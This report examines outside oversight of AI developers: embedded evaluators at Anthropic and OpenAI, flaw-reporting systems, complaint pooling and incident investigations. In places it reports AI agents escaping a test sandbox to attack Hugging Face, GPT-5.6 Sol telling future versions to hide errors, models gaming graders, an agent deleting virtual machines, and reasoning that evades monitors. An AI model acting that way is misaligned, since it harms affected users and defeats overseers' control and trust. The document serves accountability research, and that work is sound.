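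- Anthropic worries that details of its architecture could leak, because evaluators may also work for other companies. But architecture can affect safety. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, monitors that read the chain of thought would catch less. Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

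Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories agreed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction is excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted information. In return, METR's team has accepted binding confidentiality rules. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

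These rules protect METR's conclusions better than its evidence, which Anthropic heavily redacted in the November report. Readers therefore have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement if METR is more impartial.

Anthropic plans to offer other evaluators less access and independence than METR, which is so far the only evaluator in its top tier. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations, see only what the company chooses to show them, and need its approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute in public. The top tier adds employee-like access.

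SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier. It published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after this review. Starting new partners in a low tier lets the company check that they can keep secrets, but newcomers then need the company's approval to publish their first findings.

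Accenture, a consulting firm, and Faculty, an AI company Accenture bought in 2026, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic has also begun talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer.

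| Evaluator | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; one public report, with no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
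| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Apollo's pilot is the most detailed. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the agreements, Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to undermine human control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the other three claims.

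Two findings give some reason to doubt these claims. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes an earlier finding by OpenAI that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began to leave instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favour whatever the grader prefers over what the user asked for.

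Apollo should be able to investigate how such behaviour develops, whereas an evaluator with only the finished model would see only the result. Apollo will receive relevant code and datasets, along with training results that include the model's reasoning and rewards where available, and will be able to query intermediate checkpoints. If a model started hiding its mistakes halfway through training, Apollo could test the checkpoints from before and after the change, then look for examples of concealment that were rewarded between them.

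METR's assessment covers one large training run. METR can sample checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, and records from OpenAI's misalignment monitors, and can look for failures that OpenAI's own checks missed. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is narrower than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. The two have also agreed in principle on a wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not agreed on its scope.

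Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of the pilot in unusual detail. Transluce staff will work at OpenAI's offices with a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model. They can read raw chains of thought, selected alignment tests, many past transcripts, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can ask for more, and OpenAI will decide whether to provide it. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. The two organisations plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, which should also cover how test results influence decisions to release a model.

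### What evaluators can publish

All four OpenAI evaluators will publish something, but there are limits on the evidence they can include. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". This category is much wider than Anthropic's list, since almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. Apollo and Transluce can both explain how redactions affected their work.

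Transluce also can't publish results about internal-only models, for which embedding is most valuable because other outsiders can't test them. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests worked well on released models but badly on its newest internal one, it could publish only the results for the released models. The complete findings would go to the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that oversees OpenAI's safety work. Transluce can also take disputes to this committee without going through OpenAI's managers, but the public will depend on the committee to act on findings that Transluce can't publish.

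Apollo also can't publish something an OpenAI employee has told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for a week, Apollo would need to find the gap in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. The rule protects readers from gossip and mistaken memories, but it also makes it harder to report problems that left no written record.

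### The dispute over OpenAI's terms

Many safety researchers said that these terms fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. Apollo can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, although it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which is likely to discourage employees from reporting problems in confidence.

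Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of the investigation and gives each evaluator different terms. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but one participant's account supports its central complaint. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

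Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for choosing credible evaluators and useful questions, but noted that none of the four projects examines whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. Embedded evaluators are well placed to check this. Outsiders can test whether a model helps with a dangerous request, but only someone inside can find out whether managers overrode a safety team that wanted to delay the release.

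OpenAI denies that the access is superficial. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said evaluators have deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and OpenAI has a process for confirming what they learn informally. The company linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz was worried that the announcement mentioned the accord but not Altman's much stronger pledge.

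#### The dismissal of three safety researchers

The argument became more heated because OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz reports that the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately while collaborating with outsiders on safety. He does not claim to know whether the dismissals were justified.

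All three see the November terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge, and argue that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access to safety information. When he asked colleagues why these talks were necessary, since Altman had already promised employee-like access, nobody had a good answer.

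The three researchers saw the company from inside, but losing their jobs may also have made them judge it harshly. OpenAI has legitimate reasons to control confidential information, and an agreement with outsiders doesn't entitle each employee to decide what to disclose. The public evidence doesn't settle whether the three broke reasonable rules. But the dismissals may have a chilling effect either way, as Mowshowitz argues. An engineer who isn't sure what she may tell an evaluator can avoid trouble by saying very little. Clear written permission to share safety information, like the encouragement Anthropic gives its staff, would reduce this problem.

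### Evidence about public use stays with the developers

These programmes will reveal much more about training and internal use than about how the public uses AI. METR can't see customer data at Anthropic, and OpenAI chose training, internal use and alignment tests as the subjects of its first assessments. Transluce can publish findings about released models, but it will check the quality of OpenAI's tests rather than measure how those models behave in live conversations.

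The developers therefore hold most of the evidence described in earlier sections. Outsiders still can't verify Anthropic's rate of conversations that distort users' beliefs, OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of psychosis, or the actual failure rates that OpenAI compares with its forecasts.

METR will be able to find some problems that affect the public. For example, if Anthropic knew that a filter was broken and was slow to fix it, METR might discover this from internal records, and it can publish findings about incidents and company practices. But it can only find faults if there is evidence of them in the records it is allowed to see. It couldn't sample customers' conversations itself to look for failures that Anthropic had missed.

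Companies could give evaluators better evidence about public use without showing them users' private conversations. An evaluator could write the instructions for an AI judge, and the company could run the judge on production traffic and return only the counts. The evaluator could check the judge's accuracy on conversations that users had agreed to share. The evaluator would still partly rely on the company, which would control the sample, but the counts would be better evidence than figures the company had produced entirely by itself. The company would need to withhold very small counts because they could identify somebody.

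### Who pays?

Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. In practice, the evaluators have quite different relationships with the companies they assess.

Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, which will cover only computing costs, equipment and workspace. METR also refuses payment, but discloses on its *Featured Research* page that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens (units of model use) for its evaluations, research and engineering. Free tokens are much less of a conflict than a salary, because METR can't use them for anything else. But an organisation that studies unreleased models needs the companies' cooperation to do its work, even if it never takes their money, and it could lose that cooperation by publishing something a company dislikes.

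David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, is among those who doubt that METR is independent of Anthropic. According to Clubic, they point to Anthropic's ties to the AI safety movement, from which METR also came. In May, METR publicly said that one of Anthropic's arguments did not adequately support its conclusion, which is some evidence of independence. Shared assumptions could still affect METR's work in less visible ways. For example, evaluators who worry mainly about AI systems escaping human control may spend little time on harm to ordinary customers.

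The conflict is much clearer at Accenture, which Anthropic is paying directly for the first phase of its evaluation work. Each company plans to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. They also do other business together. CIO&Leader's *Accenture and Anthropic Launch Multi-Year Partnership to Drive Enterprise AI Innovation* describes a joint business group, with training for about 30,000 Accenture professionals. Enterprise AI World's *Accenture and Anthropic Collaborate to Help Organizations Scale AI-Driven Cybersecurity Operations* covers Cyber.AI, a security product that Accenture built on Claude. If Accenture's evaluators found a serious weakness in Claude, reporting it could hurt their employer's sales. Strictly separating the evaluators from the part of the firm that sells Claude-based products would help, but both would still belong to the same shareholders.

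Anthropic believes that a government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for such evaluations. The developer would then no longer pay its evaluators directly, but it could still favour lenient ones if it continued to choose them. An independent fund that both paid and appointed evaluators would deal with both problems.

OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that Mowshowitz cites, but Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's main job at OpenAI is to help the company's researchers debug and improve models, which Mowshowitz thinks looks much like contract work. This may well make the models safer, but a group that helps build a system is poorly placed to judge it afterwards.

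### Can six people evaluate an AI company?

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that the six people on METR's team, with an employee's access, will also get as many documents as an employee does and spend most of their time keeping up. He points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. He considers METR's team a worthwhile pilot and wants to know whether Anthropic will enlarge it as its models become more capable.

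Evaluators can read thousands of transcripts and still miss a problem. Suppose six evaluators each read 100 transcripts a day for 20 working days, for a total of 12,000. If the transcripts were a random sample and none contained the problem, the rule of three would put the problem's rate below 1 in 4,000. In a training run with 100 million transcripts, as many as 25,000 could still contain it.

AI judges can search far more material, but somebody has to check their work. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records. Mother Jones reports that one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. A team can use its time better by focusing on a narrow question, as Apollo plans to do, but then its findings can't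 support a general claim that the company is safe.

### Proposed standards for audits and disclosure

OpenAI is right that embedded evaluation has no settled standard, but researchers have proposed ways to describe how thorough an evaluation is. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and an assessment of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors need deep, secure access to non-public information to do this.

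The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest, AAL-1, consists of time-limited audits of particular systems, much like the best outside evaluations of recent years. The highest, AAL-4, is continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive its auditors.

None of the companies assigned a level to its arrangement in its announcement. OpenAI's pilots seem closest to AAL-1 because each has a fixed scope and at least two have a fixed length of a few weeks or months, although they offer more internal evidence than a typical outside test. METR's arrangement with Anthropic appears to go further, because its team can examine the company's practices and much of its internal information. But neither arrangement comes near AAL-4. An evaluator who can speak only to approved staff could not rule out that OpenAI had excluded the best-informed people. At Anthropic,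 METR would have trouble detecting deception that involved only the categories of information excluded from its access.

A level summarises the strength of an audit, but readers also need the details behind it. *Audit Cards* (2025), by Staufer, Yang and colleagues, proposes that every evaluation report disclose six things: who the auditors are, what they examined, their methods, what access and resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and how others could review the work. The researchers found most existing evaluation reports left out important context, such as conflicts of interest and the kind of access the evaluators had.

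Transluce's announcement already covers much of this, including access, payment, OpenAI's approval of its staff, redactions and the procedure for disputes. Transluce has also promised to document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Goodfire's terms are much vaguer. Mother Jones quotes its promise of "deep access to OpenAI's internal models and systems", but that does not specify which systems Goodfire can use or what OpenAI can withhold.

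This kind of disclosure lets readers judge how much weight a favourable finding deserves. Suppose two evaluators both report that they found no sign of sabotage. The first read 10,000 transcripts that it picked at random and interviewed any employee it wanted to, while the second read 200 transcripts that the company had picked. Only the first report would be good evidence that sabotage was rare.

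## What can users and outside researchers find and report?

Very few people have an embedded evaluator's access, but hundreds of millions use the finished products, and some run into failures that the developer's staff never looked for. Reports of such failures reach developers and the public by three main routes. Researchers can write flaw reports detailed enough for others to reproduce the defect. Users can send short complaints, which become much more informative when someone pools them and looks for patterns. Journalists can write about an event, which may then enter a public incident database.

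### Reporting a flaw

If a researcher finds a string of characters that makes chatbots from five companies ignore their safety rules, she will probably have to find and fill in five separate forms. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. The shortest form, for security flaws at OpenAI, had 7 fields, and the longest, at the research organisation MITRE, had 53. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. The researchers found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models may have the same weakness.

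Experienced researchers also struggle with how to report flaws. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop talk by Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind about his attacks on AI models, some of which had revealed personal information from training data. He had no standard procedure for disclosing such findings, and in practice he wrote a paper and put it online. If other companies have built products on the faulty model, it isn't clear whether a researcher should tell only the developer or those companies too.

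In 2025 Shayne Longpre of MIT and a large group of researchers published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which proposes a better system for outsiders to disclose flaws in general-purpose AI. It includes a worksheet for describing a flaw and a sample workflow for reporting it. It also proposes that people be able to report safety problems and other unwanted effects, as well as security holes.

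FLARE-AI, which many of the same people presented in 2026, turns this into an open-source website. A report goes through these stages:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question stops the report, and the site directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime.
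2. The reporter fills in six required fields, which include the system, the type of flaw, a description and the kinds of harm it could cause.
3. Optional fields ask for more detail, such as steps to reproduce the flaw, how common it seems to be, supporting files, and whether the reporter has already made it public. The earlier answers determine which of these fields appear.
4. The site suggests recipients, and the reporter decides which of them should get the report.

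If a report names models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the suggested recipients automatically include both companies. They may also include public databases and coordinators such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has long helped software companies deal with shared security flaws. Each recipient gets the report in a standard format that its software can read. By default the site keeps no copy, so reporters can also download a report and send it themselves.

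Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Some were security researchers, who used early versions of the FLARE-AI form to report real flaws they had already found. They found some terms ambiguous and asked for an "unknown" option for cases where they couldn't tell exactly which system was at fault. Reporters generally wanted a shorter form, while the companies that would receive the reports wanted more information. The sessions improved the form, but Longpre and colleagues didn't measure whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs, and they leave that to future research.

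AI systems can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single bad reply may not show much. An exercise at the DEF CON 32 hacker conference therefore asked participants for statistically valid reports about a model, with an independent panel to settle disputes. A claim that a model failed in 30 out of 100 attempts is much easier to check than a screenshot, and the developer can repeat the test after a fix.

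### Safe harbours and payment

To test a chatbot for dangerous behaviour, a researcher usually has to ask it for things that its terms of service prohibit. The company may be unable to tell her from someone who intends to use the answers. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues report that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. They ask developers to offer a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows the company's disclosure rules, and a technical safe harbour, which protects the researcher's account from suspension.

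Researchers ask for these promises partly because fear affects what they study. Some choose tamer subjects, such as text instead of disturbing images, and some share their findings only with close contacts. Longpre and co-authors learned this from informal discussions among themselves and with colleagues. Those discussions are good enough evidence that some researchers hold back, but they can't show how many do.

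Criminals could pose as researchers to get protected accounts. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies let trusted universities or nonprofits decide who gets one, or offer a transparent appeal to anyone whose account they suspend. Vetting researchers in advance would prevent interruptions but might exclude people who don't work for an institution. Anyone who was suspended could appeal, but they would have to stop their research until the appeal was decided.

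A company's promises also can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges or another company from suing. At the 2024 workshop, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that existing law makes allowances for security testing but needs to explicitly cover research on bias, toxicity and other harmful outputs. He also wanted examples of research that people had abandoned out of fear, which would help persuade lawmakers.

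Many AI companies have no disclosure policy that could contain a safe harbour, which is legal protection for people who report flaws. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They found that 96 (36%) had no channel for reporting flaws, and only 48 of the 264 mentioned AI risks.

A policy's scope also matters, because a promise tied to the policy may not protect work that the policy excludes. Among policies that took a position on a given problem, 90% accepted reports of model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it, and 71% accepted reports of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model. Only 45% accepted reports of harmful output, 27% accepted jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety rules) and 17% accepted invented facts. Companies have some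 reason to exclude these last problems. They can fix a flaw that leaks customers' data, but they can't yet completely stop a model from making things up, and they may not want to pay for each of a thousand examples.

Payment follows a similar pattern. By 2023, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had all started bounties that covered AI, mostly for security flaws. Google, whose bounty was still running in January 2026, excludes one of its four categories of prompt attack and directs complaints about content elsewhere. OpenAI's bounty covers security flaws in ChatGPT and its API, and users report unsafe content through a separate form. Anthropic launched a bounty for safety flaws in its models in 2024, but FLARE-AI's survey of the field still describes it as open by invitation only. An ordinary user who gets dangerous medical advice from a chatbot can report it to the developer, but is unlikely to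 be paid.

### Pooling users' complaints

Users may know only that something went wrong for them, and most won't test a system 100 times or write down the steps to reproduce a fault. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose that an organisation collect such users' reports about one system, analyse them together as they arrive, and act when they show a certain kind of pattern. They base this on the American system for reporting vaccine side effects, in which a single report proves little but an unusual number of similar ones prompts an investigation. Dai and colleagues knew of no such mechanism in mainstream use for AI.

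What can happen next depends on which organisation receives the report. A developer can withdraw a faulty version, but it can also ignore the findings or keep them secret. A hospital that buys an AI tool can't repair it, but can warn its doctors and put pressure on the supplier. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, analysed feedback from clinicians who used a note-writing tool in a large American health system. The feedback pointed to transcription errors that could endanger patients, especially those about medication and treatment, but it didn't show how great the danger was.

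Outside groups have the most independence but the least power. In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, asked volunteers to install a browser extension and report YouTube videos they regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of these videos, and that people in non-English-speaking countries had the worst experience. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm because of the findings. Outside projects also tend to depend on grants, and several like Mozilla's have closed.

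#### Is one group harmed more often?

Pooled complaints can show whether a system harms one group more than others, which no single complainant could know. Suppose a bank uses AI to assess loan applications, and 20% of its applicants are over 60. A consumer group collects 200 complaints about unfair refusals, and 70 of them come from people over 60. That is 35% of the complaints, or 1.75 times their share of the applicants.

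This could mean that the system treats older people worse, or that older people complain more readily. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, show how the two explanations fit together:

relative risk = (share of complaints ÷ share of applicants) ÷ relative tendency to report

The relative risk compares the group's rate of harm with the average for all applicants. The relative tendency to report compares the group's ratio of complaints to harmed members with the same ratio for all applicants. Mistaken complaints count too, so a group that often complains without cause has a high tendency to report.

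If people over 60 are at most 1.25 times as ready to report as the average applicant, their risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25, or 1.4 times the average. But if they are 1.75 times as ready to report, the 70 complaints are no evidence of extra harm.

Chance is a smaller problem in this example. If older people's true share of complainants were 20%, about 40 of 200 complaints would come from them, and 70 would be extremely unlikely. But their true share could plausibly be as low as 28%, which would lower the minimum risk from 1.4 to about 1.1 times the average.

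The consumer group can't tell from the complaints alone how likely people are to report a problem, because the people who kept quiet aren't in them. Some didn't know they could complain, and others didn't think it was worth the trouble. An organised campaign could also inflate the number of reports. The group could contact a random sample of applicants, including those who never complained, and ask what happened. Even a few hundred answers would help it judge whether 1.25 was a reasonable limit.

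#### Checking as the complaints arrive

An organisation that checks its complaints every day has many chances to mistake a coincidence for a pattern. Dai and colleagues avoid this with a method that works like a series of bets. Suppose the consumer group wants to know whether older people account for more than 30% of complaints, which is 1.5 times their share of applicants. It starts with an imaginary £1. Each complaint from an older person multiplies the money by 1.14, and each complaint from anyone else multiplies it by 0.94. If the true share is exactly 30%, the bets make nothing on average, since 0.3 × 1.14 + 0.7 × 0.94 = 1.

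A lucky run can still make money for a while, but the chance of ever reaching £100 is at most 1 in 100, however often the group checks. Watching several groups of people at once requires a separate pot for each and larger winnings. With 29 groups and a 10% limit on the chance of any false alarm, a pot has to reach £290 to raise an alarm. The researchers' version also adjusts the size of the bets as evidence comes in, to detect real patterns sooner.

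The method was tested on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. It checked for groups with more than twice their expected share of reports. It would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports and before studies confirmed that young men were the worst affected group.

This was easier than a real investigation because the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis. They could also use government figures on who had been vaccinated to estimate each group's expected share of the reports. Outsiders usually have no such figures for AI systems. If a third of the complaints about a chatbot came from teenagers, outsiders couldn't tell whether that was disproportionate without knowing what share of its users were teenagers.

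### What incident databases count

Pooled complaints concern one system, while incident databases record events involving any AI system, mostly from the news. The table compares three well-known collections.

| Collection | Source | What gets in | What the total counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Submissions from journalists, researchers and the public, usually with news reports | Events in which AI systems caused harm, after editors review each one | Separate events: 1,130 up to December 2024 |
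| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Software that collects news headlines from around the world | AI-related incidents, and hazards that could lead to one | Events that reached the news outlets it follows |
| MIT AI Risk Repository's incident tracker | The AI Incident Database | Incidents from that database, with added labels for the type of risk | Many of the same events again |

The figure of 1,130 comes from Piao and colleagues. Adding the MIT total to it would count the same events twice. The OECD total would also overlap with it, because the OECD and the AI Incident Database both draw on the news.

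These totals don't show how often AI systems cause harm, because the databases don't record how many people used each system without trouble. Incidents also vary widely in size. A single entry could cover OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, which reached a large share of ChatGPT's users, or one lawyer who filed a document with invented court cases. Editors choose stories partly for their novelty and may not cover the five hundredth such lawyer, so a drop in entries of this kind might only mean that newspapers had stopped reporting these cases.

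Some entries in the AI Incident Database record people's misuse of a system rather than the system's failure. In 2025 the database added a case in which the New Orleans police had used facial recognition software in a banned way. The case would belong there even if the software had identified every face correctly.

The mix of reported incidents depends on who reports them. Piao and colleagues linked 320 entries in the AI Incident Database to 47 of the vendors in their study. Most of these public incidents concerned unsafe content, while vendors' policies and academic papers concentrated on technical attacks. People might therefore see either model theft or what chatbots say as the main danger, depending on whether they read only bounty reports or only the news. Incident databases are better for showing that a kind of harm has happened, and for finding cases to investigate, than for deciding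 which harm is most common.

### What outsiders find first, and what they can't measure

Outside researchers have been particularly good at finding ways around safeguards. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues list discoveries from 2023, including many kinds of jailbreak, weaknesses in languages with little training data, and ways to remove a model's safety training by fine-tuning it through the developer's own service. Such work suits outsiders because it takes ingenuity and persistence but no data about other users, and one successful attack is enough to show that a safeguard can be bypassed.

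Users are more likely to notice changes in everyday behaviour. They complained about the declining quality of Claude's answers in August 2025, weeks before Anthropic found the causes, and their posts helped draw attention to GPT-4o's sycophancy. Dai and colleagues point out that examples of sycophancy spread unusually easily on social media, because the problem affected all sorts of people and the examples were often funny or shocking. Likes and reposts then showed that many people had the same problem, which was a crude version of the pooling described above.

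Less shareable problems can take much longer to get attention. In the spring of 2025, people described on Reddit how ChatGPT had apparently drawn their partners or relatives into spiritual delusions. Many of these cases had gone on for weeks, so the April update couldn't fully explain them. *Rolling Stone* reported on them in May, and in October OpenAI published its estimate of how many users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The problem was harder to fix than sycophancy, but Dai and colleagues suspect the form of the evidence also mattered, because a few long personal stories are easier to treat as exceptions than thousands of similar posts. Reports of a failure that affects only a small group, such as speakers of one language, might never spread.

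Social media can reveal some trends early. In a 2026 analysis of the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT, Dai and other researchers found that posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, companionship or emotional support grew substantially after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Anyone running the analysis at the time could have seen this almost as it happened. But the posts can't show what share of ChatGPT's users did the same, or whether the new model caused the change. People who post on Reddit aren't typical users, and they may have become more willing to discuss the subject.

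Outsiders face the same limit whenever they want to know how common a failure is, whether it is spreading, or whom it affects most, so they can't check forecasts based on WildChat. After a developer announces a repair, outsiders can rerun the prompts that used to fail, but they can't see whether the failure has stopped in other people's conversations.

Developers could fill part of this gap without releasing any conversations. If they published monthly numbers of users and conversations by country, language, age group and type of use, outsiders could work out each group's expected share of complaints. Outsiders could then apply the calculation from the loan example to a chatbot, though they would still have to allow for differences in how readily people report problems.

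## Who investigates after an incident?

Monitoring measures how often something happens, while investigators start from one event and try to find out what caused it, how far it spread and whether it is likely to happen again. When GPT-5.6 Sol deleted three virtual machines that its user had not named, a monitoring system could count the incident. An investigator would also want to know whether the model confused the machines or knew it had no permission, whether it had done this to other people, and whether its training had rewarded that kind of guess.

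A developer needs these answers to choose the right repair. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that a bad action does not by itself prove that a model knowingly worked against its developer. Researchers who have looked closely at worrying behaviour have mostly found innocent explanations. The post calls this kind of investigation "model forensics".

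### METR's framework

On 28 July 2026, METR published a proposal for how outside researchers could investigate an AI agent's misbehaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading those investigations or at least reviewing them thoroughly. METR's Frontier Risk Report had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, so fully investigating every one would hardly be practical.

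Investigators should first establish which models were involved, under what conditions and with which safeguards, and how the agents' reasoning changed during the incident. They should also ask whether the agents tried to deceive people, whether several copies of a model worked together, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

Investigators should then look for causes, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether it appeared suddenly. They should also check whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes or only this instance.

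Investigators need different evidence for different questions. Complete transcripts can show what the agents did and what reasons they wrote down. To learn whether the agents would have gone further, investigators have to run the same models in similar situations. To trace the behaviour to training, they need to search the training data, for example by having an AI classifier count earlier incidents of the same kind. An ablation test, in which researchers train a model without part of the data and see how it behaves, would give stronger evidence. Investigators also need to interview staff, who can explain how they set up a test and what the records leave out.

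METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. The proposal also covers how investigators should share their findings. METR soon had to negotiate this itself, because it agreed to investigate the Hugging Face breach the next day.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on a set of problems called ExploitGym when agents running on those models got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. The agents were not a released product. About 95% of those involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public, but OpenAI had switched off its safeguards against hacking for the test.

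The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual network activity. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have gained administrator-level control of an internal software service, and takes it offline |
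| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity to the breach and informs Hugging Face |
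| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the date on which OpenAI inquired as a customer. OpenAI made the connection three days later, partly by luck. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials found in OpenAI's internal investigation. When Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same attack. Until then, Hugging Face had the evidence of what the attackers did on its servers, while OpenAI had the transcripts of the agents responsible.

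OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Agents had been leaving each other messages on the internal software service since May, but the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not grasp its significance when they investigated the July outage.

### What the investigators could see

OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings. It also asked the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research to assess the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the parties agreed on seven questions on 29 July, eight days after OpenAI's disclosure. Six closely resembled questions in METR's framework and covered the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment and collaboration. OpenAI added the seventh,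 whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the misbehaviour.

The three investigators were initially due to spend two days at OpenAI, and started with about 80 transcripts the company had selected. They asked for more and received another 200 or so, along with a full copy of the main message board the agents had used to communicate.

METR used the message board to estimate how much it was missing. It took a random sample of messages and tried to find the transcript of the agent that had written each one. During the second visit, it could trace only 3 of the 15 messages that concerned the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that METR had transcripts for roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

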